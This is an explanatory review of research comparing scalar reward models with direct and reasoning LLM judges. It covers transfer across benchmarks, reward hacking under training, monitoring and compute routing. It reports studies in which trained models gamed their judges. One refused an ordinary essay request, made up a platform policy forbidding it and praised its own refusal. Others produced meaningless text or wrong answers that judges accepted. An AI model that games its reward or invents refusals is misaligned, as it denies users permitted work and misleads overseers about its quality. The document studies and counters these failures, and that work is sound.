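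| Reward model | HelpSteer2 (familiar) | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative scorer | 75.6 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 68.3 |
| Short reasoning, from people | 81.0 | 72.0 | 80.8 | 67.8 |
| Short reasoning, from QwQ-32B | 76.1 | 72.0 | 78.3 | 67.5 |
| Long reasoning, from QwQ-32B | 74.9 | 71.5 | 85.4 | 75.2 |
| Think-RM | 81.5 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 75.1 |

The most useful comparison is between the two judges that imitated QwQ-32B, because they had the same teacher. The judge with long reasoning did slightly worse than the one with short reasoning on familiar data, but 7 to 8 points better on RewardBench and RM-Bench. Reinforcement learning can't explain that gain, because neither judge was trained with it. Short reasoning transferred no better to RM-Bench than a scorer that writes nothing.

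Voting over 16 short chains did not make up the difference. It raised the RM-Bench accuracy of the judge taught by QwQ-32B from 67.5% to 68.5% and used about 6,300 tokens per comparison, compared with about 1,800 for Think-RM.

The gains again depended heavily on the task. On RM-Bench, Think-RM beat the scorer by 12.8 points in maths, 5.3 in chat, 3.2 in safety and only 0.8 in code. On HelpSteer3, it led by 7.4 points in code, tied on general requests and was slightly behind on science questions and in languages other than English. The small training set of 6,000 examples also put the scorer at a disadvantage, and Hong and colleagues blame this for its weak results even on familiar data.

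### When scorers transfer as well or better

In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (July 2026) used more data and a newer base model. They trained reward models from Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 43,201 examples covering general chat, maths, science, code, safety and misleading answers. On familiar data, the scorer ranked answers better than the trained reasoning judge, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.67 against 0.59 (1 is a perfect ranking and 0 a random one).

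The table gives accuracy in per cent on unfamiliar benchmarks. The last column shows results for LatentRM, a hybrid that writes out reasoning and then passes it to a scoring layer.

| Test | Scorer | Untrained reasoning judge | Trained reasoning judge | LatentRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Chat | 71.9 | 69.6 | 75.0 | 78.5 |
| RM-Bench, Math | 71.1 | 85.0 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| RM-Bench, Code | 65.0 | 65.5 | 66.4 | 66.8 |
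| RM-Bench, Safety | 94.8 | 90.9 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| **RM-Bench, average** | 75.7 | 77.8 | 81.3 | 82.8 |
| PPE, knowledge | 71.0 | 75.5 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| PPE, maths | 76.1 | 89.0 | 85.6 | 92.7 |
| PPE, science | 58.4 | 61.7 | 59.1 | 70.0 |
| PPE, code | 59.5 | 56.9 | 50.0 | 61.6 |
| PPE, instruction following | 64.1 | 53.2 | 52.3 | 55.4 |
| **PPE, average** | 65.8 | 67.2 | 64.0 | 72.1 |

The trained reasoning judge beat the scorer by 5.6 points on RM-Bench but lost to it by 1.8 points on PPE. The judge's advantage was mostly in maths, where it led by 20 points on one benchmark and 10 on the other. The scorer was well ahead on PPE's code and instruction-following tasks. Lee, Bai and colleagues conclude that scalar reward models transfer poorly, but their results support that only for some tasks.

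Training also made the reasoning judge worse in all five PPE categories. This may be largely due to its written scores rather than its reasoning. The judge rated several answers at once on a scale from 0 to 10, and written scores can be too coarse, as they were in tests on code. When Lee, Bai and colleagues trained a judge's reasoning with the same reward but used a scoring layer to turn it into numbers, the PPE average was 71.9%. But on instruction following, both hybrids remained far behind the plain scorer. Every figure comes from a single training run, so small differences are weak evidence.

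More training data may close much of the gap on RM-Bench. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists a score of 81.6% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B, a scorer of the same size trained on far more preference pairs. That is level with the trained reasoning judge in the table above. A larger training set probably also covers more of what the benchmark contains, so fewer of the test cases may be unfamiliar to this scorer.

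*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) tests a narrower task, checking whether a translation from ordinary language into formal logic is faithful. Its measure is the chance that a verifier scores a good translation above a bad one. On six unfamiliar styles of logic, a plain generative verifier beat a step scorer on five, including ProverQA (0.82 to 0.59), and lost on FOLIO (0.60 to 0.77). Most of the step scorer's deficit was not caused by poor transfer, because it was already well behind on familiar data (0.76 to 0.96). On three of the six unfamiliar styles, the step scorer did slightly better than on familiar data.

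These tests provide little evidence about taste, because every task that Lee, Lee and colleagues used has a checkable answer, as does the correctness half of PPE. *RMGAP* (2026) comes closer to testing it, with 1,097 cases that each have four answers in controlled styles and prompts that call for different preferences. Some prompts are paraphrases, which test whether a reward model's choice is stable. Among 24 reward models, scalar ones had the best balance of accuracy and consistency, while generative ones got much worse on writing. The best model reached only 70.0% on pairs. The models differ in base model and training data, so the benchmark can't show what reasoning contributed. Discriminative scorers had also dropped sharply on another test of creative writing, so neither family has been shown to transfer reliably to matters of taste.

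### What each family learns from its labels

The usual pattern probably arises because the two families begin training with different abilities. A discriminative scorer's scoring layer is new, so it learns what makes an answer good entirely from the preference data. In cases the data doesn't cover, the scorer can only extend the cues that worked in training. A judge can already compare answers before any training. The untrained Llama model scored 77.8% on RewardBench, so training only had to adjust that ability.

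Reasoning has a further benefit on tasks where the judge can use a method to check the answer. Recalculating an answer works the same way whoever wrote the solution, even though correct solutions from different sources look different. In the July 2026 test, the scorer fell from 86.7% on RM-Bench's easy comparisons to 61.6% on the hard ones, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The trained reasoning judge fell only from 86.2% to 75.9%. The use of a method would also explain why the gains from reasoning are largest in maths and small or absent where the judge has no method to apply.

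A related result comes from value models, which predict how well a partly finished solution will turn out. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found that a generative value model had modestly lower error than a discriminative one on familiar maths problems, and more than 50% lower error on the harder problems of AIME 2024.

If scorers transfer badly because of the cues they learn, different training should help, and there is some evidence that it does. *ContextPRM* (2025) describes a step scorer that is given only the question, the previous step and the current step, with labels for whether the step follows. It therefore can't rely on the rest of the solution, and it learns more about logical connections than about facts in one subject. When its scores weighted the votes among sampled answers, accuracy in nine subjects far from maths rose by 6.5 points over a plain majority vote. VersaPRM,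 a conventional step scorer trained on the same solutions, raised it by 2.2 points. In maths, however, accuracy with ContextPRM dropped by 2.2 points.

The gain also depended on the training subject. When trained on a single subject, ContextPRM gained an average of 3.6 points with psychology, 3.4 with philosophy, 1.7 with physics and 1.2 with history. Each version started from a scorer already trained on maths solutions, so the less mathematical subjects may have helped because they were new to it.

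Judges usually need fewer labels. Lee, Lee and colleagues retrained each of their four designs on one subject at a time and tested it on that same subject. Compared with training on all 14 subjects, both scorers lost a lot of accuracy, while both judges lost little and sometimes improved. This doesn't test transfer to an unseen subject, but it shows that scorers depend more than judges on training examples from other subjects. The single-subject training sets had only 81 to 500 questions, so the scorers may have lost accuracy as much from the lack of data as from the lack of variety.

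A judge that writes no reasoning can still learn a new task from few labels. Wang, Gan and colleagues trained their direct judge, GRAM, first to write pairs of answers, which needs no preference labels, and then to judge answers using general preference data. After further training on 3,000 labelled comparisons of summaries, it scored 75.6% on judging summaries. A reward model trained on all 92,000 comparisons scored 77.8%. For a team with a few thousand labels in a new field, a direct judge prepared this way is therefore an alternative to a reasoning judge, and it avoids the computation needed to write out reasoning.

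Fixed benchmarks give only limited evidence about how well a reward model will transfer to a particular product. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes searching a large pool of unlabelled prompts for the cases on which two reward models disagree most. A trusted judge then decides only those cases, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the results into a ranking. A developer could do the same with prompts from the new domain and answers from the model they plan to use, with experts settling the disagreements. Because this method selects unusual cases, the developer would also need a random sample to estimate the winner's accuracy in ordinary use.

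## Whether the gains hold when a model is trained against the judge

The accuracy figures in the previous sections come from fixed sets of answers. When a developer trains a model against a judge, the model's answers shift toward those the judge rewards, including those it rewards by mistake.

### How rare errors become common

Suppose that a judge gives ordinary answers 6 points out of 9, but gives 9 points to one odd kind of bad answer. If the model writes that kind of answer once in 1,000 attempts, an accuracy test would hardly register the error. Developers often train with a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and the best trade-off between reward and penalty has an exact solution:

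p(y) = p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here p₀(y) is the original probability of answer y, r(y) is the judge's score, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.3, a 3-point lead multiplies the odds of the bad answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so its probability rises from 0.1% to about 96%. Real training may stop well before this point, but it pushes the model in this direction. Researchers call the result reward hacking.

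Best-of-N also selects for the judge's errors, although it can only pick from answers the original model already writes. In one experiment in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs. With one program per problem, the share it accepted was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed the unit tests. When it picked the best of 16, the gap was 59 points, while the share that passed barely changed (27% and 29%). Malik and colleagues found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-N results well, but that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good results in reinforcement learning.

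In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B separately with two judges that had scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks. One was Qwen3-14B, and the other was RRM-32B, the reasoning judge that did so well on maths pairs. The reward rose in both runs, but the model's average score on separate tests improved with Qwen3-14B as the judge and collapsed with RRM-32B.

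The quality of the reasoning may explain the difference. Gemini 3 Pro judged that 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 came with reasons that missed what made one answer better, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Across the reward models in the study, ordinary accuracy correlated with results after training at only 0.22 to 0.38, while the share of pairs with both a correct verdict and sound reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. The study covers only a handful of reward models, so the one collapse may account for much of the gap between these correlations.

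### Direct and reasoning judges as trainers

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, from March 2026, gives the most detailed comparison of direct and reasoning judges when models are trained against them. A large judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reasoned at length about answers to general chatbot requests and scored them from 0 to 9. The researchers treated its scores as correct and trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of them. Direct judges learned to output only the score, while reasoning judges first learned to imitate the large judge's chains of thought and were then trained with reinforcement learning.

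Next, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. They then had the large judge score the models' answers to 1,000 new prompts. The table reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the large judge | Large judge's scores for the trained models |
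|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct | 87.8 | Poor by the end |
| 14B, direct, with the large judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Poor by the end |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Very high |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Very high |
| 4B, reasoning, without the imitation stage | 85.1 | Poor by the end |
| 8B, reasoning in about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Mixed |
| 8B, reasoning in about 43 tokens | 79.9 | Poor by the end |

The 14B direct judge agreed with the large judge slightly more often than the 4B reasoning judge did, but it was far less useful for training, as measured by the large judge's scores. Most models trained against direct judges eventually got the maximum score from their own judge while their scores from the large judge fell. A bigger direct judge delayed this decline and led to a higher peak score from the large judge. The researchers tried four strengths of the penalty for drifting from the original model,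 but none prevented the decline.

### What the high scores consisted of

When the researchers read the answers of the Llama model trained with the 4B reasoning judge, they found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests. The numbers above are therefore not enough to show that reasoning judges are much better trainers. When a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words about habits that lead to success, the model claimed that platform policy forbids writing text. It then marked the end of its response, added a note praising the refusal, and made up a policy that banned this exact request. The model used the same strategy consistently across the roughly 100 answers the researchers inspected.

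GPT-OSS-120B gave the refused essay a 9, even though it was instructed to treat answers crafted to get a high score as very poor. Rewriting the instructions to target this pattern didn't help. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark. The Llama model scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative writing prompts, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on hard technical prompts, but a version trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers reached 86.2%, about level with o3. The models trained from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 did worse on the benchmark.

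Models learned to game both kinds of judge. The large judge marked down the tricks that worked on direct judges but rewarded the ones that worked on reasoning judges, probably because the reasoning judges had imitated its thinking and picked up its weaknesses. It did not reward the tricks of models trained against judges that skipped the imitation stage, which fits this explanation. The study concludes that an effective judge needs access to the large judge's reasoning. But the high scores came from tricks, so that access may have mattered mainly because it made the same tricks work on both judges.

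### The opposite ranking for stories

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov ran a similar experiment on creative writing in October 2026 and got the opposite result. Their large judge was a 32-billion-parameter direct judge trained on Reddit votes. They used its labels to train Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and trained the reasoning judges using only reinforcement learning.

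On fixed pairs of stories, the reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. When models were trained against the judges, however, the direct judges produced the model with the higher peak rating in seven of eight settings, and in five of the eight the lead clearly exceeded the uncertainty in the ratings. Higher accuracy did not always help even within one kind of judge. Training against a 4B reasoning judge worked better when the judge was 79.2% accurate than after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

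Both studies fit the idea that a model scores best when the judge it was trained against resembles the large judge. The large judge reasoned before judging in the March study and gave direct verdicts in the October study. The lack of an imitation stage may also explain why the October reasoning judges failed, since the March judges without one failed too.

Some evidence suggests that the October lead is partly specific to the large judge. In the two settings that Raychev and colleagues rechecked, the models trained with direct judges led by 135 and 269 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 69% and 82% of comparisons. When a different model, Qwen3-235B, compared the stories, these models won 17 of 40 (42.5%) and 25 of 40 (62.5%). In the first setting, 94% of the stories from the model trained with the direct judge shared the same opening line.

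### A test of simple manipulation

*Thinking Reward Models Have a Self-Blind Spot*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, found that reasoning made a reward model easier to manipulate. It compared a discriminative scorer, a direct judge and a reasoning judge, all trained on the same critique data, by making six kinds of superficial change to the answers they scored. Five of the changes lowered the scores from all three models. The sixth raised only the reasoning judge's score, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Asking the reasoning judge whether an answer was an attempt to game it raised the scores of manipulated answers slightly more than those of genuine ones.

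The workshop study and the March study seem to conflict because they measured different things. The workshop study changed existing answers in six ways chosen in advance, so it can't show which reward model would stay reliable longest while a model trains on its scores. The March study did test this, but it had no discriminative scorer, and its large judge could not detect the tricks that worked on the reasoning judges.

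The judge's training and size probably matter as well. The March judges learned from the reasoning of a much larger model, and the 1.7B reasoning judge did worse than the 4B and 8B ones. Models trained against it got worse according to the large judge, though less so than models trained against the 1.7B direct judge. Reasoning may therefore make a well-trained judge harder to game in some ways, but also let a simple trick mislead the judge through its reasoning. Neither study shows that a reasoning judge is safe to train against.

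### Tasks with checkable answers

Maths and code provide better evidence because their answers can be checked without relying on a large judge model. This table shows the scores of Qwen3-8B before and after Lai and colleagues trained it on chat prompts with different reasoning judges. Some judges learned only from whether their verdicts were right, while others also had to give sound reasons. AIME tests maths and LiveCodeBench tests coding, while Arena-Hard answers are judged by a language model.

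| Judge used in training | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.6 | 50.8 | 26.5 |
| 8B, verdicts only | 58.3 | 47.4 | 53.1 |
| 8B, verdicts and reasons | 64.2 | 51.5 | 59.5 |
| 14B, verdicts only | 64.8 | 50.1 | 55.9 |
| 14B, verdicts and reasons | 67.2 | 49.4 | 60.2 |

None of these judges improved the model's maths, and the 8B judge trained only on verdicts made it much worse. The two 8B judges were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3 (72.9% and 73.1%), so a developer relying on the usual test would not have foreseen this. The large gains on Arena-Hard may be real, but the March study shows why high ratings from a language model are weak evidence after this kind of training. Every judge here reasons, so the results don't show what reasoning itself contributes. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a 72B reward model led to about 3% higher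 accuracy on AIME 2025 than a 7B one, while results on code differed by less than 1%.

A model trained directly on maths problems can still learn to exploit its judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* trained a 1.5B model on grade-school problems against direct judges. With a 1.5B judge, the share of the model's answers that the judge accepted rose from 78% to 99%, while its true accuracy fell from 61% to 43%. With a 7B judge, acceptance rose from 66% to 78% and accuracy stayed at 61%. Rewarding correct answers instead of accepted ones raised accuracy by about 5 points, so the problem came from the judges rather than the training method.

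Having the judge solve the problem first can keep a model from learning to fool it. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, training Qwen3-4B on its own direct verdicts raised the share of answers it accepted from 72% to 94%, though only about 20% were right. When the judge instead solved each problem without seeing the answer, and accepted only answers that matched its own, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers during training, but the model's true accuracy stayed flat. On code, writing its own solution first helped an 8B judge but made a 1.7B judge, whose solutions were mostly wrong, easier to fool.

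A reasoning judge can also be exploited even when it is given the correct answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5B reasoning judge to compare maths answers with a reference. The training improved the judge's test results, but after about 450 rounds of training against it, another model learned to get rewards by producing single symbols or meaningless text. A 3B judge that gave its verdict without reasoning first showed no such problem. The two judges also differ in size and training, so the result is stronger evidence for that particular 3B judge than for direct judges in general.

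### What to monitor during training

The judge's own score is the least informative number to watch, because it rises whether the model is improving or cheating. A developer should plot it against a measure that plays no part in training. For tasks with right answers, this can be accuracy on problems whose solutions the judge never sees. If a is the model's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of right answers that it rejects, then:

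acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × m

The gap can't exceed 1 − a, so a model that is usually wrong has the most room to fool its judge.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied open-ended tasks in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check the training judge. At each checkpoint, they took the rubric criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

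A panel can miss tricks that work on many models, such as the refusals, which worked on both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1. The panel also should not be part of the reward. When *More Convincing, Not More Correct* trained a model against three judges from different families together, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and a fourth judge not used in training also accepted wrong answers more often.

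Mahmoud and colleagues also describe a signal that needs no other judge. They had the trained model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. The gap closely tracked the panel's scores, and the two measures reached their best points within 100 training steps of each other. But the gap can't reveal a flaw in the rubric. Even with the stronger training judge, panel members who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while those who judged overall quality without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. Evaluations should therefore include some comparisons made without the rubric.

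People should also read random samples of answers, especially after a sudden jump in reward. In the March study, scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up. Anyone who read a few answers after that would have noticed the refusals. If a trick appears in 10% of answers, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one example. Refusal rates, answer length and repeated opening lines are easy to track automatically. Once people have found a trick, a separate detector can look for more cases. In the workshop study, a 3B classifier trained on about 1,400 examples reliably spotted the manipulation, but the reasoning judge could not.

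## Deciding when to let the judge reason

A developer can have the same judge reason about some comparisons and give quick verdicts on others. Because the gains from reasoning differ so much between tasks, even a simple rule for when to reason can keep most of the accuracy with much less compute.

### A rule for each category

The simplest approach is to sort comparisons by what settles them and choose a default for each kind.

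| What settles the comparison | Default | Test it against |
|---|---|---|
| A result the judge can work out, as in maths or code | Reasoning | A direct verdict, or a scorer trained on similar tasks |
| A fact the judge may not know | A source or reference answer in the prompt | The same prompt with more reasoning |
| A refusal policy or house style | A direct verdict with the policy in the prompt | The same prompt with reasoning |
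| Taste | A direct judge or scorer trained on readers' choices | Reasoning with a short list of criteria |

The evidence for these defaults comes mostly from small open models and public test sets, so the developer should run the on/off test on a labelled sample from each category. If the two modes give different verdicts on 20% of pairs, a sample of 300 pairs is enough to confirm a 10-point gain in accuracy but not a 2-point gain.

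A hypothetical service makes 1,000 comparisons an hour and has 3,000 units of compute for them. A direct verdict takes 1 unit, so giving one for every comparison leaves 2,000 units for reasoning.

| Category | Comparisons | Direct accuracy | Accuracy with reasoning | Extra units per comparison | Points gained per extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and code | 300 | 78% | 93% | 10 | 1.5 |
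| Harmful requests | 200 | 84% | 88% | 2 | 2.0 |
| Chat | 500 | 80% | 80% | 4 | 0 |

Maths and code have by far the largest gain per comparison, but harmful requests gain more per unit, so they come first. Reasoning about all 200 harmful-request comparisons takes 400 units and adds 8 right verdicts. The other 1,600 units are enough to reason about 160 maths and code comparisons, which adds 24 more. The total rises from 802 right verdicts to 834. Using the same 2,000 units on randomly chosen comparisons would give about 822.

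If the judge reasoned about everything, it would get 855 verdicts right and use 6,400 units. Reasoning about everything except chat would give the same 855 right verdicts but use only 4,400 units. If a rubric could raise accuracy on harmful requests to 88% without reasoning, the service could use all 2,000 units on maths and code and get 840 verdicts right.

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If a wrong verdict on a harmful request does five times as much damage as one on a maths problem, the developer should multiply the gain in that row by five.

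The rule also doesn't identify which 160 of the 300 maths and code comparisons should get reasoning. The direct verdict is already right on 234 of the 300, so a method that could find the other 66 would gain much more accuracy from the same budget.

### Learning which comparisons need reasoning

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang and colleagues built a router called RACER to decide when a judge should reason. They ran each Qwen3 judge with and without reasoning on about 40,000 labelled pairs, half of them from maths and code, and recorded whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it took. An embedding model turns the prompt and both answers into numbers that represent their content. A small neural network then uses these numbers to predict whether reasoning is worth the extra tokens, before the judge gives any verdict.

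Training looks for the routing policy π that solves this problem:

max over π of [ min over ρ̃ of E[r(z, a, l)] ], subject to max over ρ̃ of E[c(z, a)] ≤ C

- z is the prompt with its two answers, and l is the label that says which answer is better.
- a is the router's choice, 1 for reasoning and 0 for no reasoning.
- r is 1 if the judge's verdict in the chosen mode matches the label, and 0 otherwise.
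- c is the cost of the chosen mode, where 1 is the cost of judging without reasoning, and C is the budget for the average cost.
- ρ̃ is a reweighted version of the training data. It can be any reweighting within a set distance of the original, measured by KL divergence.
- E is the average over the reweighted data and the router's choices.

Without ρ̃, the formula would maximise average accuracy within the budget. The reweighting prepares the router for a different mix of comparisons in use. The router has to do well even if the cases it gets wrong become more common, and stay within budget even if the cases that use more of it become more common. A wrong verdict gets e^(1/τ) times the weight of a right one, where τ is a setting, so the factor is 2.7 with τ = 1 and 7.4 with τ = 0.5. Cases that use more of the budget gain weight in a similar way.

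The two kinds of reweighting help in different situations. In one experiment, the cost of reasoning relative to a direct verdict was lower on the new data than on the training data. Every version of the router stayed within budget, and reweighting for accuracy gave the best results. In another experiment, the relative cost was higher on the new data, and reweighting for cost kept the router within budget but lowered accuracy. Neither kind can add cases that the training data lacks. If the training data contains no legal questions, for example, the router can't learn from it how the judge handles them, however the data is reweighted.

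On familiar data, RACER matched and often beat the accuracy of always reasoning, with about half the computation. It can beat always reasoning because reasoning leads the judge to get some verdicts wrong that it would otherwise get right. On three held-out benchmarks with a budget of 4, RACER's average accuracy was 72.2% for the 1.7B judge, 85.8% for the 4B judge and 90.0% for the 8B judge. The best of three other learned routers scored 0.6 to 1.1 points lower.

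Those averages show that RACER is a good router, but they show less about how much the budget lowers accuracy. Across all of the study's evaluation data, the 1.7B judge scored 78.4% when it always reasoned, well above RACER's 72.2%, and the 8B judge scored 87.9%, below RACER's 90.0%. This comparison is rough because the two sets of averages may weight the benchmarks differently, but it suggests that a small judge, which needs reasoning more often, loses more accuracy under a tight budget.

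Zhang and colleagues didn't compare RACER with a fixed rule for each category. Much of RACER's advantage over random routing may come from recognising maths and code, which a developer could do without training a router. A router is worth training only if it beats the category rule on new data using the same compute. Training one also takes thousands of labelled pairs, so a team with a few hundred should start with the category rule.

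### Using the judge's own uncertainty

A judge can also start with a quick verdict and reason only when that verdict seems uncertain. This needs no trained router, but someone still has to choose how uncertain a verdict must be to trigger reasoning.

*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes E-GRM, a generative reward model that measures uncertainty by how much its sampled answers disagree. It samples five quick answers in parallel. If at least four agree, it returns that answer. Otherwise it writes several chains of thought, and a small scorer picks the best one. On MATH, a set of competition problems, E-GRM skipped the long reasoning 58% of the time. Its accuracy was 78.4%, compared with 75.2% for a version that always reasoned.

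In the published table, the trigger reduced compute by 33% and time by 35%. The paper's text gives larger savings, 49% and 62%. The 49% seems to be a misreading of the table, where compute rises by 49% without the trigger.

These MATH results measure how often the model solved a problem, so they are only indirect evidence about judging. Agreement among samples also means less when there are only two possible verdicts. Five random guesses at an open-ended maths answer will almost never agree, but five random choices between answers A and B will produce at least four matching verdicts 37.5% of the time. Requiring all five to match lowers this to 6.25%. A developer who uses this method to compare pairs of answers should use a stricter threshold or more samples.

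The probabilities behind a single quick verdict are a cheaper signal. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, use this measure of confidence:

confidence = | log P(A) − log P(B) |

P(A) and P(B) are the judge's probabilities for the two verdicts. At the default threshold of 5, the judge reasons unless one verdict is at least e⁵ (about 148) times as likely as the other. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* describes a similar judge that also checks how much probability it assigns to words other than the two verdicts. The table shows both judges' accuracy in per cent.

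| Judge | Test | Never reasons | Reasons when unsure | Always reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL, 14B | RewardBench | 90.5 | 92.4 | 92.8 |
| CAMEL, 14B | RM-Bench | 74.8 | 81.9 | 84.2 |
| CAMEL, 14B | JudgeBench | 65.2 | 69.1 | 71.6 |
| Fast-Slow, 8B | RewardBench | 87.5 | 92.0 | 91.9 |
| Fast-Slow, 8B | RM-Bench | 80.3 | 87.9 | 88.2 |
| Fast-Slow, 8B | JudgeBench | 65.1 | 73.0 | 72.4 |

CAMEL kept 83% of the gain from reasoning on RewardBench but only 61% on JudgeBench, the hardest of the three benchmarks. The Fast-Slow judge kept nearly all of the gain, but it used reasoning for 61% of the comparisons. It saved 39% of the tokens on RewardBench and only 6% on JudgeBench. A confidence trigger therefore saves the most tokens when many comparisons are easy.

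In principle, better routing could achieve much more. On JudgeBench, reasoning changed 180 of the Fast-Slow judge's 700 verdicts from wrong to right and 127 from right to wrong, and at least one of the two modes was right 90.3% of the time. No router could realistically reach that figure, because some of those right verdicts were luck. If two judges guessed at random, at least one would be right 75% of the time.

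The quick verdict can also come from a different model than the one that reasons. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained an 8-billion-parameter scorer that compares two answers and sent its uncertain cases to DeepSeek-R1. On RM-Bench, the scorer alone reached 68.0% and R1 alone 88.1%. Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to R1 gave 81.9%, compared with 77.1% when the same number of pairs were chosen at random. But in RewardBench's Safety category, random routing did slightly better at the highest rate of calls to R1 (91.6% against 90.0%).

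Xu and colleagues distinguish between cases where a scorer is uncertain because a pair is unlike its training data and cases where it is uncertain because people would disagree about the pair. A stronger judge can help in the first case but may add little in the second, so their router measures how far a pair is from the training data. A trigger based only on how close the two verdicts are would send many matters of taste to the reasoning judge and mostly waste the extra compute. A developer can avoid this by turning the trigger off for categories where the on/off test found no gain.

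A lack of confidence can also come from the scoring format. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) had GPT-5 score chatbot answers one at a time from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two thirds of the comparisons between similar answers were ties. When two answers tied but one was better according to the reference labels, GPT-5 chose one 98% of the time if shown both together, and 78.5% of these choices were right. A developer who sees many ties should try showing the judge both answers together before paying for longer reasoning.

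### When the judge is confident and wrong

A trigger based on uncertainty can't catch the judge's confident mistakes. For example, it would have accepted the discriminative scorer's 0.999 for the wrong solution to the cable-package problem.

In the Fast-Slow tests, the trigger missed 64 of the 1,523 wrong quick judgments that reasoning would have corrected, or 4%. The exact share is uncertain because the study's counts for the separate benchmarks add up to 1,803. A trigger that picked the same number of comparisons at random would have missed about 39%.

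Confident errors are probably more common when the worse answer looks better. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests JEV, a judge that outputs a label and its probability without writing any text. Over 4,850 judgments, JEV was 1.7 points less accurate than GPT-6 and 277 times cheaper. Its confidence was a weaker guide to whether it was right on pairs in which style favoured the wrong answer, because it was often confident in that answer. If a developer expects polished but wrong answers, as in maths and code, it is safer to have the judge reason about every pair in that category than to rely on its confidence.

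Asking the judge how sure it is may not help. In a dice experiment in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026), a judge stated near-certainty when it had no information, and choosing which cases to pass on by its lowest stated confidence worked no better than choosing at random. Landesberg had more success asking GPT-5 for the probability that one answer was better than the other. The stated probabilities had an average calibration error of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for the probabilities of the verdict tokens. Dice are an artificial test, and the two studies asked for confidence in different ways, so a developer should check any confidence signal against labelled pairs before using it.

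Even if a trigger caught every confident mistake, a stronger judge might not correct them. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the combined verdict of three stronger language models repeated 82 of 83 confident errors by versions of JEV. The judges may share blind spots, or some of the labels may be wrong. People should therefore review some of these cases before the developer pays for more reasoning.

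To find mistakes that the quick judge makes confidently once it is in use, the developer can send a small random share of its verdicts, perhaps 1 or 2%, to the reasoning judge and have people decide the disagreements. People should also check a few cases where both modes agree. If the error rate rises in one category, the developer should repeat the on/off test there.

The scorer's confident mistakes matter more when a model trains on the verdicts, because comparisons the scorer is confident about never reach the reasoning judge. The model could learn to write answers that the scorer confidently but wrongly prefers. When Xu and colleagues trained a model with their router, it scored 29.8% on Arena-Hard with about 18% of comparisons sent to R1, compared with 28.1% using the scorer alone and 28.5% using random routing at a similar rate. These small gains are encouraging, but they don't show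 whether the model had begun to exploit the scorer's confident mistakes.

### How much reasoning to allow

Many newer models let the developer set the level of reasoning effort, and using the lowest level that works can save a lot of compute. In the October 2026 comparison by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, judges marked answers with the verified answer in the prompt. Their accuracy averaged 96.5% at default (medium) effort and 96.4% at low effort, with 623 and 644 errors respectively out of 18,000 verdicts at each level.

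Low effort did no worse on the 47 most disputed answers either, with 64.5% accuracy compared with 64.2%. The largest drop for any one model was one point, for GPT-5.6 Terra. The wording of the prompt had more effect, at least on the kind of error judges made. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81% of errors with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest and strictest prompt.

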